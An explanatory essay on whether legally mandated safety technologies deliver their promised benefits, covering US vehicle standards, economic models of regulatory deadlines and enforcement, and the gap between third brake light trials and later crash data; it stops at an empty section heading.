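# Do Mandated Safety Technologies Work as Advertised? The Record of Laws That Require Technology Before It Is in Use

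## What it means to require a safety technology by law

A safety technology mandate is a law or regulation that requires manufacturers to build a protective device, or a set level of protection, into the products they sell. Seat belts, airbags and reversing cameras became standard equipment in American cars at least partly this way. Most mandates cover equipment that already works, but a few cover equipment that hardly any product carries yet, or that no company has managed to sell. In those cases, legislators are relying on manufacturers' engineers without knowing whether they will succeed.

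Laws that require a technology before it is in use have had mixed results. The US Congress ordered steep cuts in exhaust pollution in 1970, and carmakers began fitting catalytic converters around 1975. Congress ordered drunk-driver detection for new cars in 2021, and that mandate remains unmet. There is more than fifty years of evidence on how often such laws deliver what their backers promised, but people who argue about it often mean different things by "it worked", so the terms need careful definition.

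### Kinds of mandate, and the alternatives

A technology-forcing mandate is a legal requirement that nothing on the market can meet when the law is made. A diffusion mandate requires every producer to install working technology that some already sell. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is a clear case of diffusion. The US requirement for all light vehicles began in September 2011, but the system was already standard on 23% of model lines in the 2004 model year, according to *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body.

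A technology-forcing mandate may fail because the device never comes, or comes late and costs too much. When a mandate instead spreads a device that already exists, the main doubt is whether the law changed anything. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, follow the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards, as it moved from the first kind of mandate to the second. Until 1974 the agency mainly wrote rules, some of which demanded equipment that carmakers had no plans to develop. It lost badly in court and turned to recalls. When it returned to rulemaking around the turn of the century, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing. Mashaw and Harfst suspect that much of this equipment would have reached nearly every car anyway, but they also think that waiting for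 the industry may well have led to more deaths. Both can be true, since the mandates that are safest for an agency to issue are often the ones that add least.

Regulators also choose between a performance standard, which sets the result and leaves the means open, and a design standard, which names the device or method. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) point out in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, a study of US car regulation, that a technology-forcing law can take either form, by demanding performance that current technology cannot reach or by naming a technology that still needs development. A performance standard lets firms look for the cheapest way to comply. A design standard saves them that search but gives them little reason to improve on the device or method it names. Under either standard, regulators have to judge how far an industry can advance its technology, which is hard to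 do from outside it.

A law's wording can also mislead about whether it requires a particular technology. The US airbag rule of the early 1970s was written as a performance standard. It limited the injuries that a test dummy could register in a crash and did not explicitly require airbags. Carmakers challenged the rule in a federal appeals court, arguing that only an airbag could satisfy it. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit found nothing in the record to contradict them.

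Safety equipment also spreads without a legal requirement, sometimes because buyers want it. Researchers from the University of California, Davis, writing in Access Magazine, found that demand for airbags had outpaced the rules by the early 1990s, and that carmakers later added more airbags than regulations required.

Safety ratings also rely on buyers wanting safer cars. NHTSA gives new models up to five stars for crash safety, and it expected its ratings to cover about 87% of the new fleet for model year 2025. It also gives checkmarks to driver-assistance features that pass its performance tests (NHTSA, 2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, gives its own awards and keeps making the criteria stricter. According to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *IIHS pushes improvements in crash avoidance with 2026 awards*, 63 vehicles had qualified under the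 stricter 2026 criteria, compared with 48 at the same point a year earlier.

Twenty carmakers pledged to NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that nearly all their vehicles would have automatic emergency braking by the production year that began in September 2022. The pledge was not enforceable in court. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that the feature was standard on 78% of model lines by model year 2023.

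### Four tests of a mandate

A mandate has worked if the technology arrives on time, it functions, people use it, and it reduces harm by about as much as predicted. A technology can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

Around 1970, seat belts were in 77 to 80% of American vehicles, according to Lee and colleagues. The Sixth Circuit cited a Swedish study of more than 28,000 accident cases in which nobody wearing a lap and shoulder belt died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. But most Americans didn't wear their belts. According to the court record, use was 20 to 30% for lap belts and 1 to 5% for the lap and shoulder combination. With so few people wearing them, belts could not reduce deaths by nearly as much as the Swedish figures suggested.

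NHTSA responded by requiring "passive" restraints, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. This solved the problem of people not using the technology, but putting it in every car took much longer than the agency had planned. In 1969 the agency announced that it wanted airbags in new vehicles by January 1972. According to the Davis researchers' account in Access Magazine, Congress eventually required dual airbags in all cars from the 1998 model year, about 25 years after that first target.

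The test of reduced harm is a little different from the other three, because its result depends on the forecast as well as the device. A device that saves a thousand lives a year fails if its sponsors promised five thousand but passes if they promised nine hundred. The promised figure matters because legislators weigh costs against it.

### Reading the evidence

Efficacy is how well a device works in a trial or under test conditions. Effectiveness is how much harm it prevents in ordinary use across the population. The gap between them can be large even for a good device. Automatic braking for pedestrians might stop every time for a dummy on a sunlit track, but real pedestrians also cross roads in the dark, where *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) reports that it works less well. The article also cites an estimate from the insurers' institute that the technology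 cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% among cars that have it. The Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that 21% of registered vehicles had it in 2023. Multiplying the two gives a national reduction of about 6% in pedestrian crashes, assuming that equipped cars are driven about as much as the rest.

An ex ante estimate is a prediction of costs or benefits made before a rule takes effect, and an ex post evaluation is a measurement made afterwards. Airbag costs show how much the two can differ. In the 1970s and early 1980s, estimates ranged from $200 to $2,000 per vehicle, with carmakers' figures averaging about two and a half times those of regulators and insurers. A later analysis of the driver's airbag in a 2000 Ford Taurus put its cost at about $190, as the Davis researchers report in Access Magazine (all figures are in 2002 dollars). The comparison is somewhat rough, since the early estimates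 assumed very different production volumes and the Taurus figure covers only one seat, but the carmakers' estimates were still far off.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the rule. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) forecast how quickly several features would spread with and without a hypothetical mandate for 2016 models, and found that the mandate would bring some of them to 95% of vehicles up to six years sooner. On that forecast, the mandate would deserve credit only for the harm prevented by having the features up to six years earlier, because the later benefits would have come without it.

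A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that had a given outcome. If four of ten similar mandates met their deadlines, a forecast for the next one should start at 40%, before anyone considers its details. People then mostly argue about which cases count as similar. For example, a long run of successful mandates to spread existing technology is weak evidence about a device that nobody has built.

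### Why results take so long to show

Vehicle rules generally apply to new vehicles, and old ones stay on the road for years. If owners replace one-fifteenth of all cars each year, always the oldest ones, and every new car has the required device, it takes seven and a half years for half of all cars to have it.

But people also wreck newer cars. Suppose instead that every car, old or new, has the same chance of leaving the road in a given year. Then the share without the device shrinks to 14/15 of its previous value each year, and the equipped share after *t* years is

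1 − (14/15)^*t*

which reaches one half after about ten years. The truth lies somewhere between seven and a half years and ten, because old cars do most of the leaving but not all of it.

One-fifteenth is slightly too high for the United States today. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports just over 16 million new registrations in 2024 and 289 million vehicles in operation, or about one in eighteen. Mobility Global's *U.S. VEHICLE SALES UNLIKELY TO REGAIN PRE-PANDEMIC LEVELS THIS DECADE* (2026) forecasts little change, with 16.1 million sales in 2026. At one in eighteen, replacing half the fleet takes between nine and twelve years.

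The last stage, in which the technology spreads to nearly all vehicles on the road, is slower still. The United States has required rear cameras on new light vehicles since May 2018. Although some carmakers had offered them since 2002, the Highway Loss Data Institute estimated that only 57% of registered vehicles had one in 2023, and it does not expect 95% until 2040. It expects stability control to reach 95% in 2034, some 23 years after the requirement began. In a newer forecast from the institute, which the National Safety Council reproduces, about 78% of vehicles have rear cameras by 2029.

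A mandate's effect is hard to judge early. Three years after a rule takes effect, only about one car in six is new enough for the rule to cover. Even an excellent device will barely change national death totals by then, and a bad winter or a recession could easily change them more. The effect is hardest to detect for a device that no carmaker sold before the rule, because its share of the fleet starts from zero.

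### The legal test for a US vehicle standard

In the United States, a vehicle safety technology becomes mandatory through a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS), a binding requirement for new vehicles that NHTSA issues on behalf of the Secretary of Transportation. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards*, each standard must be "practicable", "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" and "be stated in objective ...". Several mandates have stalled or survived because of these requirements.

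"Practicable" covers both engineering and economics. In the airbag case, the carmakers argued that NHTSA could require only devices that were ready to install. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that if the agency had to wait for carmakers to develop devices voluntarily, the country would be back where it was before Congress passed the 1966 vehicle safety act. NHTSA may therefore engage in technology-forcing, setting standards that manufacturers can meet only by spending more on research. It may not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, but nobody has defined these limits very exactly.

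The judges largely deferred to NHTSA on the need for safety. Belts did better in some crashes and airbags in others, and the judges left the choice between them to the agency.

The agency had far more trouble with the requirement that its compliance test be objective. The court held that a test is objective if it gives identical results under identical conditions and if instrument readings, rather than officials' opinions, determine who passes. NHTSA's crash dummy did not meet this standard because its specifications allowed a neck anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck affected the forces recorded in the dummy's head. Two laboratories could follow the instructions and get different results for the same car. A rule can therefore fail because nobody has a reliable way to measure compliance, even when the danger is real and the device is promising.

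An order from Congress does not always exempt a standard from the test in § 30111. A 2021 law, reproduced in notes to the U.S. Code, gave the Secretary one year to require stronger rear guards on trailers, which stop a car from sliding underneath. The law ordered protection outright for crashes into the center of the trailer's rear and for those in which half the car's width strikes it. For crashes with a 30% overlap, it ordered protection only if the Secretary found that such a rule would satisfy § 30111. For limousine crash protection, the same law let the Secretary send Congress a report explaining why there would be no standard. A congressional mandate for a device may therefore be an instruction to an agency that places no duty yet on any manufacturer. A standard normally takes effect 180 days to a year after the agency issues it, though the Secretary can set another date for good cause,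 and a technology-forcing rule usually needs a later one.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from cars

Cars dominate the record because regulators have long set safety rules for them and people have collected data on the results. Federal vehicle standards date from the 1960s and cover many devices. Registration and insurance records show which models had which equipment, and NHTSA and the insurers' institutes routinely evaluate features. For some devices, such as the third brake light, researchers can compare trial results from before the rule with crash data from after it. The fleet also turns over slowly, so cars with and without a device share the roads for years and researchers can compare them.

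Around 1970, the same carmakers faced technology-forcing rules on both exhaust and occupant protection, each from a new federal agency. Lee and colleagues call this as near to an ideal natural experiment as a historian could want. The carmakers fought both sets of rules. Emission controls arrived anyway, though later than Congress had planned, while passive restraints progressed intermittently.

Even so, this long record has gaps. The Davis researchers reported in Access Magazine that when they began studying the effects of past vehicle regulation, little was known even about its direct costs. Its benefits are just as hard to measure. American road death rates have fallen sharply since the 1960s, but Mashaw and Harfst note that NHTSA, in its own research, attributes much of the fall to factors other than safety technology.

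## Why a legal deadline may or may not produce a working technology

A legal deadline encourages research by making it costly for a company to have no device when the date arrives. The cost depends on whether the government will enforce the rule, which depends partly on how much research companies have done by then. Economists have modeled this circular problem since the 1980s, often with carmakers in mind. The models offer a possible explanation for why similarly worded mandates can have very different results.

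### The case for forcing

Companies underinvest in safety that buyers can't see or that protects somebody else. Suppose a device adds $100 to the price of a car and is worth $60 to the driver and $90 to people outside the car. The device is worth more than it costs, but a driver who counts only the $60 won't pay for it, so carmakers have little reason to develop it. Similarly, according to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that individual consumers would not choose to spend more on cars with cleaner exhaust, so regulation had to shape the market.

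A mandate also guarantees customers. If every new car must have a device from a certain date, whoever develops it can expect to sell millions, even if the developer is a parts supplier and not a carmaker. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, studied equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from power-plant exhaust. They found that regulation prompted more invention than public research spending did, and that even the anticipation of regulation had an effect. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, used patent applications to track research on car emissions under US rules enacted between 1970 and 1998. They concluded that the rules had led to innovation and made American firms more innovative relative to foreign rivals.

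Patents are only a partial measure, because a company can patent a device that never works well enough to sell. The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2011) warns that when companies do research to satisfy a rule, they can end up with "dud" products.

### What regulators don't know

Companies know better than the regulator how hard the engineering is, but they may not want to share what they know. A company that makes quick progress shows the regulator that a stricter standard is feasible, and may then have to meet one. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives companies a reason to develop the technology slowly or to hide their progress.

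*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) applied game theory to technology-forcing rules. According to *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), Yao assumed that the regulator can't commit to a standard in advance and doesn't fully know the industry's potential to innovate. Under these assumptions, an industry that decides on its research jointly has an incentive to invest too little. A regulator who sees slow progress can't easily tell whether the problem is hard or the companies aren't trying.

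Regulators may not learn more about a new technology by consulting several competing firms. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator deciding whether to approve an innovation when only the firms developing it know its effects. In the model, competition between the firms makes it harder for the regulator to get that information from them. Regulators can also investigate for themselves. *Establishing the State of the Art* (Vinsel) describes the technical assessments and hearings that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether carmakers could meet the limits in the 1970 Clean Air Act.

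Acting early can also lock in an immature design. Once companies have built factories and test procedures around one device, a better one has to displace it. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE, warns that overly prescriptive rules risk this lock-in, particularly in digital markets, where the technology's direction is uncertain. A performance standard doesn't always avoid the problem because, as Lee and colleagues note, regulators sometimes base it on a prototype.

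### Whether the government will enforce its own deadline

If no carmaker has a working device by the deadline, enforcing the rule would mean stopping car sales, so the government would probably back down. If companies expect that, they have no reason to do the research, and the government does back down. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because the government wants to promise enforcement beforehand but no longer wants to carry it out at the deadline.

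Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, pointed out that this reasoning proves too much, because carmakers did install pollution controls in the 1970s. Kleit, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, explained this by splitting the government in two. The agency in charge always wants to enforce, because it answers to the congressional committee that wanted the law. The president weighs the costs to the whole country and may prefer to grant relief, but may not be able to control the agency. The company has to guess which of them will get their way. (Kleit had read a 1985 draft of Yao's paper and described it as assuming that the government can commit. Either the model changed before publication or Kleit and Puller read it differently.)

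In Kleit's model, a company faces a standard in each of two periods. It can improve its product early or wait until the government has decided whether to enforce the standard, when improvements generally cost more. A president who can overrule the agency has a reason not to grant relief in the first period, because doing so would reveal that power and the company would then do no early work in the second. The president will accept that consequence to excuse a large shortfall, but not a small one. A company that doesn't intend to comply will therefore miss the standard "by a great deal" to make relief more likely.

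Kleit also calculated how sure companies would need to be of enforcement before they complied. When the government cared almost as much about the second period as the first, companies would comply only if they thought the chance of a president strong enough to intervene was below a limit of 43 to 55%, depending on the cost of late improvements. When the government gave the second period little weight, as it might just before an election, the limit fell to between 15 and 20%. Kleit concluded that a government may need to be less "reasonable" for its threats to work.

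David Gerard, who has studied technology-forcing in the car industry, argues that regulators will enforce a standard that firms are close to meeting. If the standard looks infeasible, he says, their threats to enforce it lack credibility, especially against a large manufacturer with many unionized workers (reported in Klein, 2009, *A Second Act for the CAFE Standards*).

However, *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that in some contexts a government does best to threaten regulation without being certain to impose it, and that companies would find this threat credible.

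### When a company wants the stricter rule

Companies sometimes lobby for tougher standards. In Puller's model, a regulator announces a standard and companies do research to make compliance cheaper. The regulator then looks at the results and adjusts the standard, and finally the companies compete for customers. A company that understands this sequence keeps adding research until, for the last bit it does,

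savings on its own costs + gain from rivals' higher costs = loss from a stricter standard + loss from rivals copying + cost of the research

A company that can comply cheaply may welcome a strict standard because its rivals' costs will rise more than its own. Models that treat the industry as a single decision-maker leave out this incentive.

In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator who couldn't commit did no research. The regulator required a cut of 77% in the pollution from each unit, compared with 90% under commitment, and achieved 83% of the possible benefit instead of 98%. With two competing companies, the regulator achieved 99% of the possible benefit even without commitment. When one company found compliance moderately harder than the other, the lack of commitment led to more research. But once 80% of each company's technology leaked to the other, neither did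 any research.

Puller gives some real cases that seem to fit. DuPont spent more than $400 million on substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals and supported international limits on the chemicals. Some analysts saw this as a way to gain an edge over smaller producers. In 1991, the oil company Unocal showed California regulators its research on cleaner gasoline without telling them about its pending patents. The state's new standard overlapped with Unocal's patent claims, and courts later let the company collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed.

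Puller warns that the numerical results are sensitive to the formulas used. The model also assumes that any company can meet any standard if it spends enough on each unit, so it doesn't apply to a device that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Two carmakers and a deadline

The same rule can lead to opposite results, as a small example shows. Two carmakers face a deadline for a device that neither has. Each can spend 200 on research, which has a 50% chance of success whether or not the other's research succeeds. If either succeeds, the regulator enforces the rule, and a carmaker without the device loses 1,000. If neither succeeds, the regulator extends the deadline and neither loses anything further.

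Tying enforcement to success in this way is fairly realistic. According to *Green Technology Development and Adoption* (Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf, 2016), an agency considering a tighter pollution standard often looks at what share of firms can meet it, because a higher share suggests that the standard is feasible.

The expected losses are:

| | B invests | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | A loses 450, B loses 450 | A loses 200, B loses 500 |
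| **A does nothing** | A loses 500, B loses 200 | Neither loses anything |

If both invest, each spends 200 and has a one-in-four chance of losing 1,000 because it fails while the other succeeds. That adds an expected loss of 250, for a total of 450. A carmaker that dropped out would save the 200 but lose 1,000 half the time, for an expected loss of 500, so both keep investing. If neither invests, neither loses anything, and a carmaker that started research alone would spend 200 and gain nothing. Both situations are stable, meaning that neither carmaker can do better by changing course alone.

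Both carmakers are better off if neither invests, and doing nothing is also the less risky choice for each. If *q* is the chance that the other carmaker invests, investing costs 200 + 250*q* and doing nothing costs 500*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 0.8, so a carmaker will invest only if it thinks its rival is at least 80% likely to do the same. Raising the penalty to 8,000 lowers that threshold to 10%. But no penalty can make it worthwhile to start research alone, because nobody pays the penalty if nobody has the device.

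Joint research could make innovation less likely. A venture that made decisions for both carmakers would choose to do nothing, because each would then lose nothing instead of 450. Puller notes that joint ventures can suppress innovation if all research goes through them, but that the possibility of independent research may prevent this.

The incentives change if a parts supplier already has a working device and will sell it to anyone. The regulator can see that compliance is possible and enforces the rule whatever the carmakers do, so a carmaker can no longer avoid the expense by doing nothing. If the supplier charges 600 for everything a carmaker needs, a carmaker that does no research pays 600. One that invests in research expects to pay 500 (200 for the research, plus a 50% chance of having to buy the device anyway), so it will invest. At a price of 300, it would skip the research and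 buy the device. In both cases, its cars have the device by the deadline.

Without a supplier, two carmakers that both invest will both fail a quarter of the time, and the deadline will slip. The supplier also removes this risk. A real supplier might hesitate to come forward, however, if its main customers were the carmakers opposing the rule.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Many products pass through more than one company before they reach a user, and a rule may cover only some of those companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer sets the system's initial level of safety, and the specialist can raise it. They share the revenue, which rises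 with the final level of safety. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds.

In the simplest version, with an even split of revenue and every other parameter set to one, the developer brings safety to *s*₀, the specialist brings it to *s*₁, and their profits are

developer: ½*s*₁ − *s*₀²  specialist: ½*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, so it reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to ensure that safety reaches 0.49, slightly below the unregulated level. The developer then stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 with or without help. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist does all the safety work and barely breaks even.

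With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter, but a floor of 0.5 or higher can't. Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the specialist will lower safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get a share.

Stronger rules on both companies work better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. An unenforced agreement wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would profit by doing less than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 games in which companies chose performance as well as safety, and again found that some rules backfired and others left both companies better off.

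These results depend on the optimistic assumptions that buyers pay more for safer products and that the regulator never grants relief. The model therefore leaves out safety improvements that buyers can't see, which are the reason for many mandates, and uncertainty about enforcement, which can make mandates fail. Still, the results are a reason to worry about mandates that require slightly less than an industry already does, which regulators might otherwise consider useless but harmless.

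### When a regulator should wait

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied the opposite of a missed deadline, a company moving too fast. In their model, a technology may be beneficial or harmful, and people learn which partly by using more of it and partly by letting time pass. Expanding its use is risky because the expansion can't be reversed, while waiting delays any benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to expand than society would like, perhaps because others bear some of the harm.

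One proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises as it learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows. The company may expand more slowly without penalty. If it does, it sees some value in caution, and because it wants faster expansion than society does, its caution also benefits society.

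Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit across the different ways the company might learn. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with a guarantee this robust that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. In Kleit's case, the regulator did have a reason to abandon the deadline. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them, and capping a risky technology differs from ordering companies to invent a protective one. But installing safety equipment is also hard to reverse. A car with a poor device may stay on the road for well over a decade, so a regulator can gain by waiting for better evidence before requiring the device in every car.

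### What the historical cases should show

If these models are roughly right, technology-forcing deadlines should mostly end in either compliance or a long delay. One extension should make another more likely, because companies learn that the deadline can move. Having an outside supplier with a working device should help a great deal, perhaps more than a large penalty would. Mandates should also work better when one company has a lead it can protect with patents, and worse when companies pool their research or can easily copy each other.

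ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) gives a partly similar list, based on a review of the research literature. Its twelve conditions include a competitive industry, a credible threat of enforcement and little chance that higher authorities will force regulators to relax the rules. Another, which these models mostly leave out, is that companies need spare resources to do the work.

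A simpler explanation is that companies meet the easy rules and miss the hard ones. *The fit and misfit of technological capability responses to vehicle emission regulation* offers some support for this. American carmakers readily accepted low-emission vehicles, which built on technology they knew, but resisted zero-emission vehicles, which didn't. If difficulty decided the outcome, simple and cheap devices should arrive on time whoever enforces the rule. Gerard and Lave (2007) found otherwise in *Experiments in technology forcing*, which compared the 1970 Clean Air Act with the 1969 airbag rule. They attributed the very different results to politics and the way regulators carried out the rules, and ruled out differences in cost or complexity. They compared only two cases, but their findings favor the models over the simpler explanation.

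Companies' cost forecasts are also likely to be too high before a deadline, because a company gains from seeming unable to comply. The early airbag estimates fit this pattern. None of these models covers how drivers use the device once they have it, so a deadline could succeed in every respect the models cover and still produce something that drivers switch off.

These ideas are hard to test against history because legislators don't choose their targets at random. They are more likely to require a device after someone has shown them a promising prototype, so a run of successes might only mean that they picked easy problems. Puller describes a related difficulty in measuring how much companies manipulate their research to influence regulators. It would require comparing how companies respond to rules they can influence with how they respond to rules they can't.

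## Field trials before a mandate and results after it

Before requiring a safety device, a regulator can install it in some vehicles, leave it out of similar ones and compare their crashes. Researchers did this in the 1970s for the center high-mounted stop lamp, the third brake light in the middle of a car's rear. NHTSA required the lamp on new cars from the 1986 model year. The lamp needed no invention, carmakers installed it on time, and it lights up whenever the driver brakes, so the only real doubt was how many crashes it would prevent. NHTSA tracked its effect for a decade and found that it prevented about an eighth as many as the trials had suggested.

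### The trials

Ordinary brake lights sit low and to the sides, where a following driver may mistake them for taillights or turn signals. A separate lamp near the driver's line of sight should be quicker to notice. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps in Passenger Cars* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) reports that the lamp shortened reaction times by 0.11 seconds in NHTSA's tests. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about five feet in that time.

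An early trial tested a pulsing amber light on San Francisco taxis. According to Jalopnik's *Thank A Psychologist For Your Third Brake Light*, 343 cabs received the light by random assignment and 160 did not. *Rear-End Collisions Reduced* (Voevodsky, 1974) reported that the equipped cabs had 60.6% fewer rear-end collisions per mile.

NHTSA then sponsored a larger trial with 2,100 taxis in the Washington area, beginning in 1975. The trial compared four lighting systems (TR News, *Rear Guard*, 1989). One group of cabs had a single high center lamp added to the usual lights, and another had two high-mounted lamps that signaled both braking and turning. A third had modified low lamps that kept the running lights separate from the brake and turn signals, and the rest kept their original lights. *Rear Guard* reports that the center lamp reduced crashes by 50% on average. Kahane's *An Evaluation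 of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps Based on 1987 Data* (1989) reports a 54% reduction, counting only crashes in which another vehicle hit the cab from behind while the cab was braking.

Taxi drivers aren't typical motorists, so NHTSA repeated the experiment with 5,400 telephone company vehicles, half of which had the lamp. The fleet covered 55 million miles in 12 months, and the vehicles with the lamp had 53% fewer rear impacts while braking than those without it (Reilly, Kurke and Buckenmaier, 1981, *Validation of the Reduction of Rear-End Collisions*). The insurers' institute ran its own trial with New York taxis, in which the lamp roughly halved rear-end collisions (Rausch, Wong and Kirkpatrick, 1981, *A field test of two single center, high mounted brake light systems*).

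A further trial on California taxis tested whether a lamp that flashed to signal deceleration would do better than a steady one. It didn't.

### The results on a common scale

The trials counted only rear impacts in which the struck car was braking, because the lamp is off otherwise. Police reports seldom record whether the struck car was braking, so later studies measured the reduction in all rear impacts. About 67% of rear impacts in the trials involved braking. If the lamp has no effect when it is off, a 53% reduction in braking crashes equals a 35% reduction in all rear impacts. Kahane (1987), in *The Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, calls the higher percentage a "larger slice of a smaller pie", because both percentages represent the same number of prevented crashes.

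That report contained the first results from ordinary traffic, using police reports from the summer of 1986. Cars from the 1985 model year, most of which lacked the lamp, were in 1,860 rear impacts and 5,602 other collisions with vehicles, compared with 1,571 and 5,469 for 1986 models. The ratio of rear impacts to other collisions was 13.5% lower for the newer cars. About a tenth of the 1985 cars already had a lamp, usually because their owners had added one. Adjusting for those cars raises the estimated reduction to 15% of all rear impacts, or 22% of braking crashes.

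Kahane's 1989 evaluation used 1987 data from 11 states and found a 17% reduction in braking crashes, with confidence bounds of 13 to 21%. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, used insurance claims from 1986 to 1991 and found 5% fewer rear-end collisions of all kinds. Kahane and Hertz analyzed police data from eight states and found a long-term reduction of 4.3%, with bounds of 2.9 to 5.8%.

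| Source of estimate | Reduction in braking crashes | Reduction in all rear impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Washington taxi trial | 54% | 36% |
| Telephone-company trial | 53% | 35% |
| New York taxi trial | 51% | 34% |
| Kahane, summer 1986 data | 22% | 15% |
| Kahane, 1987 data | 17% | 11% |
| Farmer, 1986–91 data | about 8% | 5% |
| Kahane and Hertz, 1989–95 data | about 6.5% | 4.3% |

The conversions assume that the trials' 67% share also holds in police and insurance data, which nobody has confirmed, but they do correct a common comparison. In *The High Mounted Brake Lamp*, Mortimer (1999) compared an expected reduction of 50% with a measured 4%, but the first figure covers only braking crashes and the second covers all rear impacts. Across all rear impacts, the effect fell from about 35% to 4.3%, which is still far below expectations, but by a factor of eight instead of twelve.

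### Why the lamp did less than expected

Some of the apparent decline after 1986 was a statistical artifact. Newer cars tend to have a higher proportion of rear impacts than older ones, perhaps because older cars pass to younger, more aggressive drivers or to places with less traffic. In Florida's 1987 data, 1986 models had a 7% lower rate of rear impacts than 1985 models but a 20% higher rate than 1980 models. Comparing the 1986 and 1980 models without accounting for age could therefore have made the lamp look harmful.

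Kahane's 1989 evaluation adjusted for a car's age but assumed that the age effect was equally strong every year. Kahane and Hertz found that it was weak in the first few years, so the adjustment had been too large. They estimated an 8.5% reduction in all rear impacts for 1987, compared with the earlier 11.3%. The 15% estimate for 1986 came from a small sample, and the true figure could have been 7% or lower. Kahane and Hertz used about 25 times as many crash records and estimated 5.1% for that year.

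They also checked their method by comparing model years that all had the lamp or all lacked it. The average false effect was about 0.2%, so the 4.3% effect is unlikely to be an artifact of the method.

#### Novelty

The best-known explanation is a novelty effect, in which drivers noticed the lamp when it was unusual and paid less attention to it once it was common. The trials put it on a few thousand cars among millions. By 1987, about a quarter of American cars had one, and by 1995 most did. Kahane and Hertz found that the reduction in rear impacts fell from 8.5% in 1987 to 7.2% in 1988, then averaged 4.3% from 1989 to 1995 with no significant trend.

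Research on visual attention offers a possible explanation. *Applying Visual Attention Theory to Transportation Safety Research and Design* (Mcintyre, 2012) reviews experiments in which people found a target more quickly when it differed from everything around it than when it shared features with its surroundings. A third brake light would stand out less once the surrounding cars also had one.

In 1987 the lamp seemed especially good at preventing crashes of three or more vehicles, perhaps because drivers could see it through the windows of the car in front. In 1989–95 it worked better in two-vehicle crashes, preventing 5.5% of them but only 2.5% of the larger ones. Drivers may have learned to ignore a lamp two cars ahead, but Kahane and Hertz note that taller vehicles and tinted glass may also have blocked their view of it.

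The 1986 figure doesn't fit the novelty explanation, because the lamp was rarer that year than in 1987 but had a significantly smaller measured effect. The observed decline in its effect, from 8.5% to 4.3%, is also only about a seventh of the gap between the trials and the long-term result. Much of the novelty could have worn off before 1987, since owners had already bought millions of lamps for older cars, but no study measured how drivers responded during that period. Novelty probably explains the later decline, and it may or may not explain most of the rest of the gap.

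#### Unusual drivers and minor bumps

The choice of fleets for the trials is a weaker explanation. Trials with telephone-company employees in four regions had almost the same result as trials with taxi drivers in two cities. More importantly, the lamp works on the driver behind, who in every trial was whoever was on the road. Kahane and Hertz found that its long-term effect hardly varied with that driver's age or sex.

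The kinds of crashes counted may matter more. Drivers in the trials reported every impact, including bumps that caused no damage, while police reports usually cover crashes above a damage threshold. An extra five feet of stopping distance might prevent many gentle bumps but few serious collisions. However, the lamp later proved about equally effective in injury and property-damage-only crashes, which suggests that severity made little difference, at least above the reporting threshold. Drivers presumably also knew whether their car had the lamp, and their reports determined whether a crash counted as involving braking. That could have biased the results, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gap between 4% and 35%.

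TR News reports that in the first two NHTSA trials, the lamp helped most at night and around dawn and dusk. In later crash data, it was about twice as effective in daylight. So the trials mispredicted both when the lamp would work best and how much it would help.

#### Mortimer's critique

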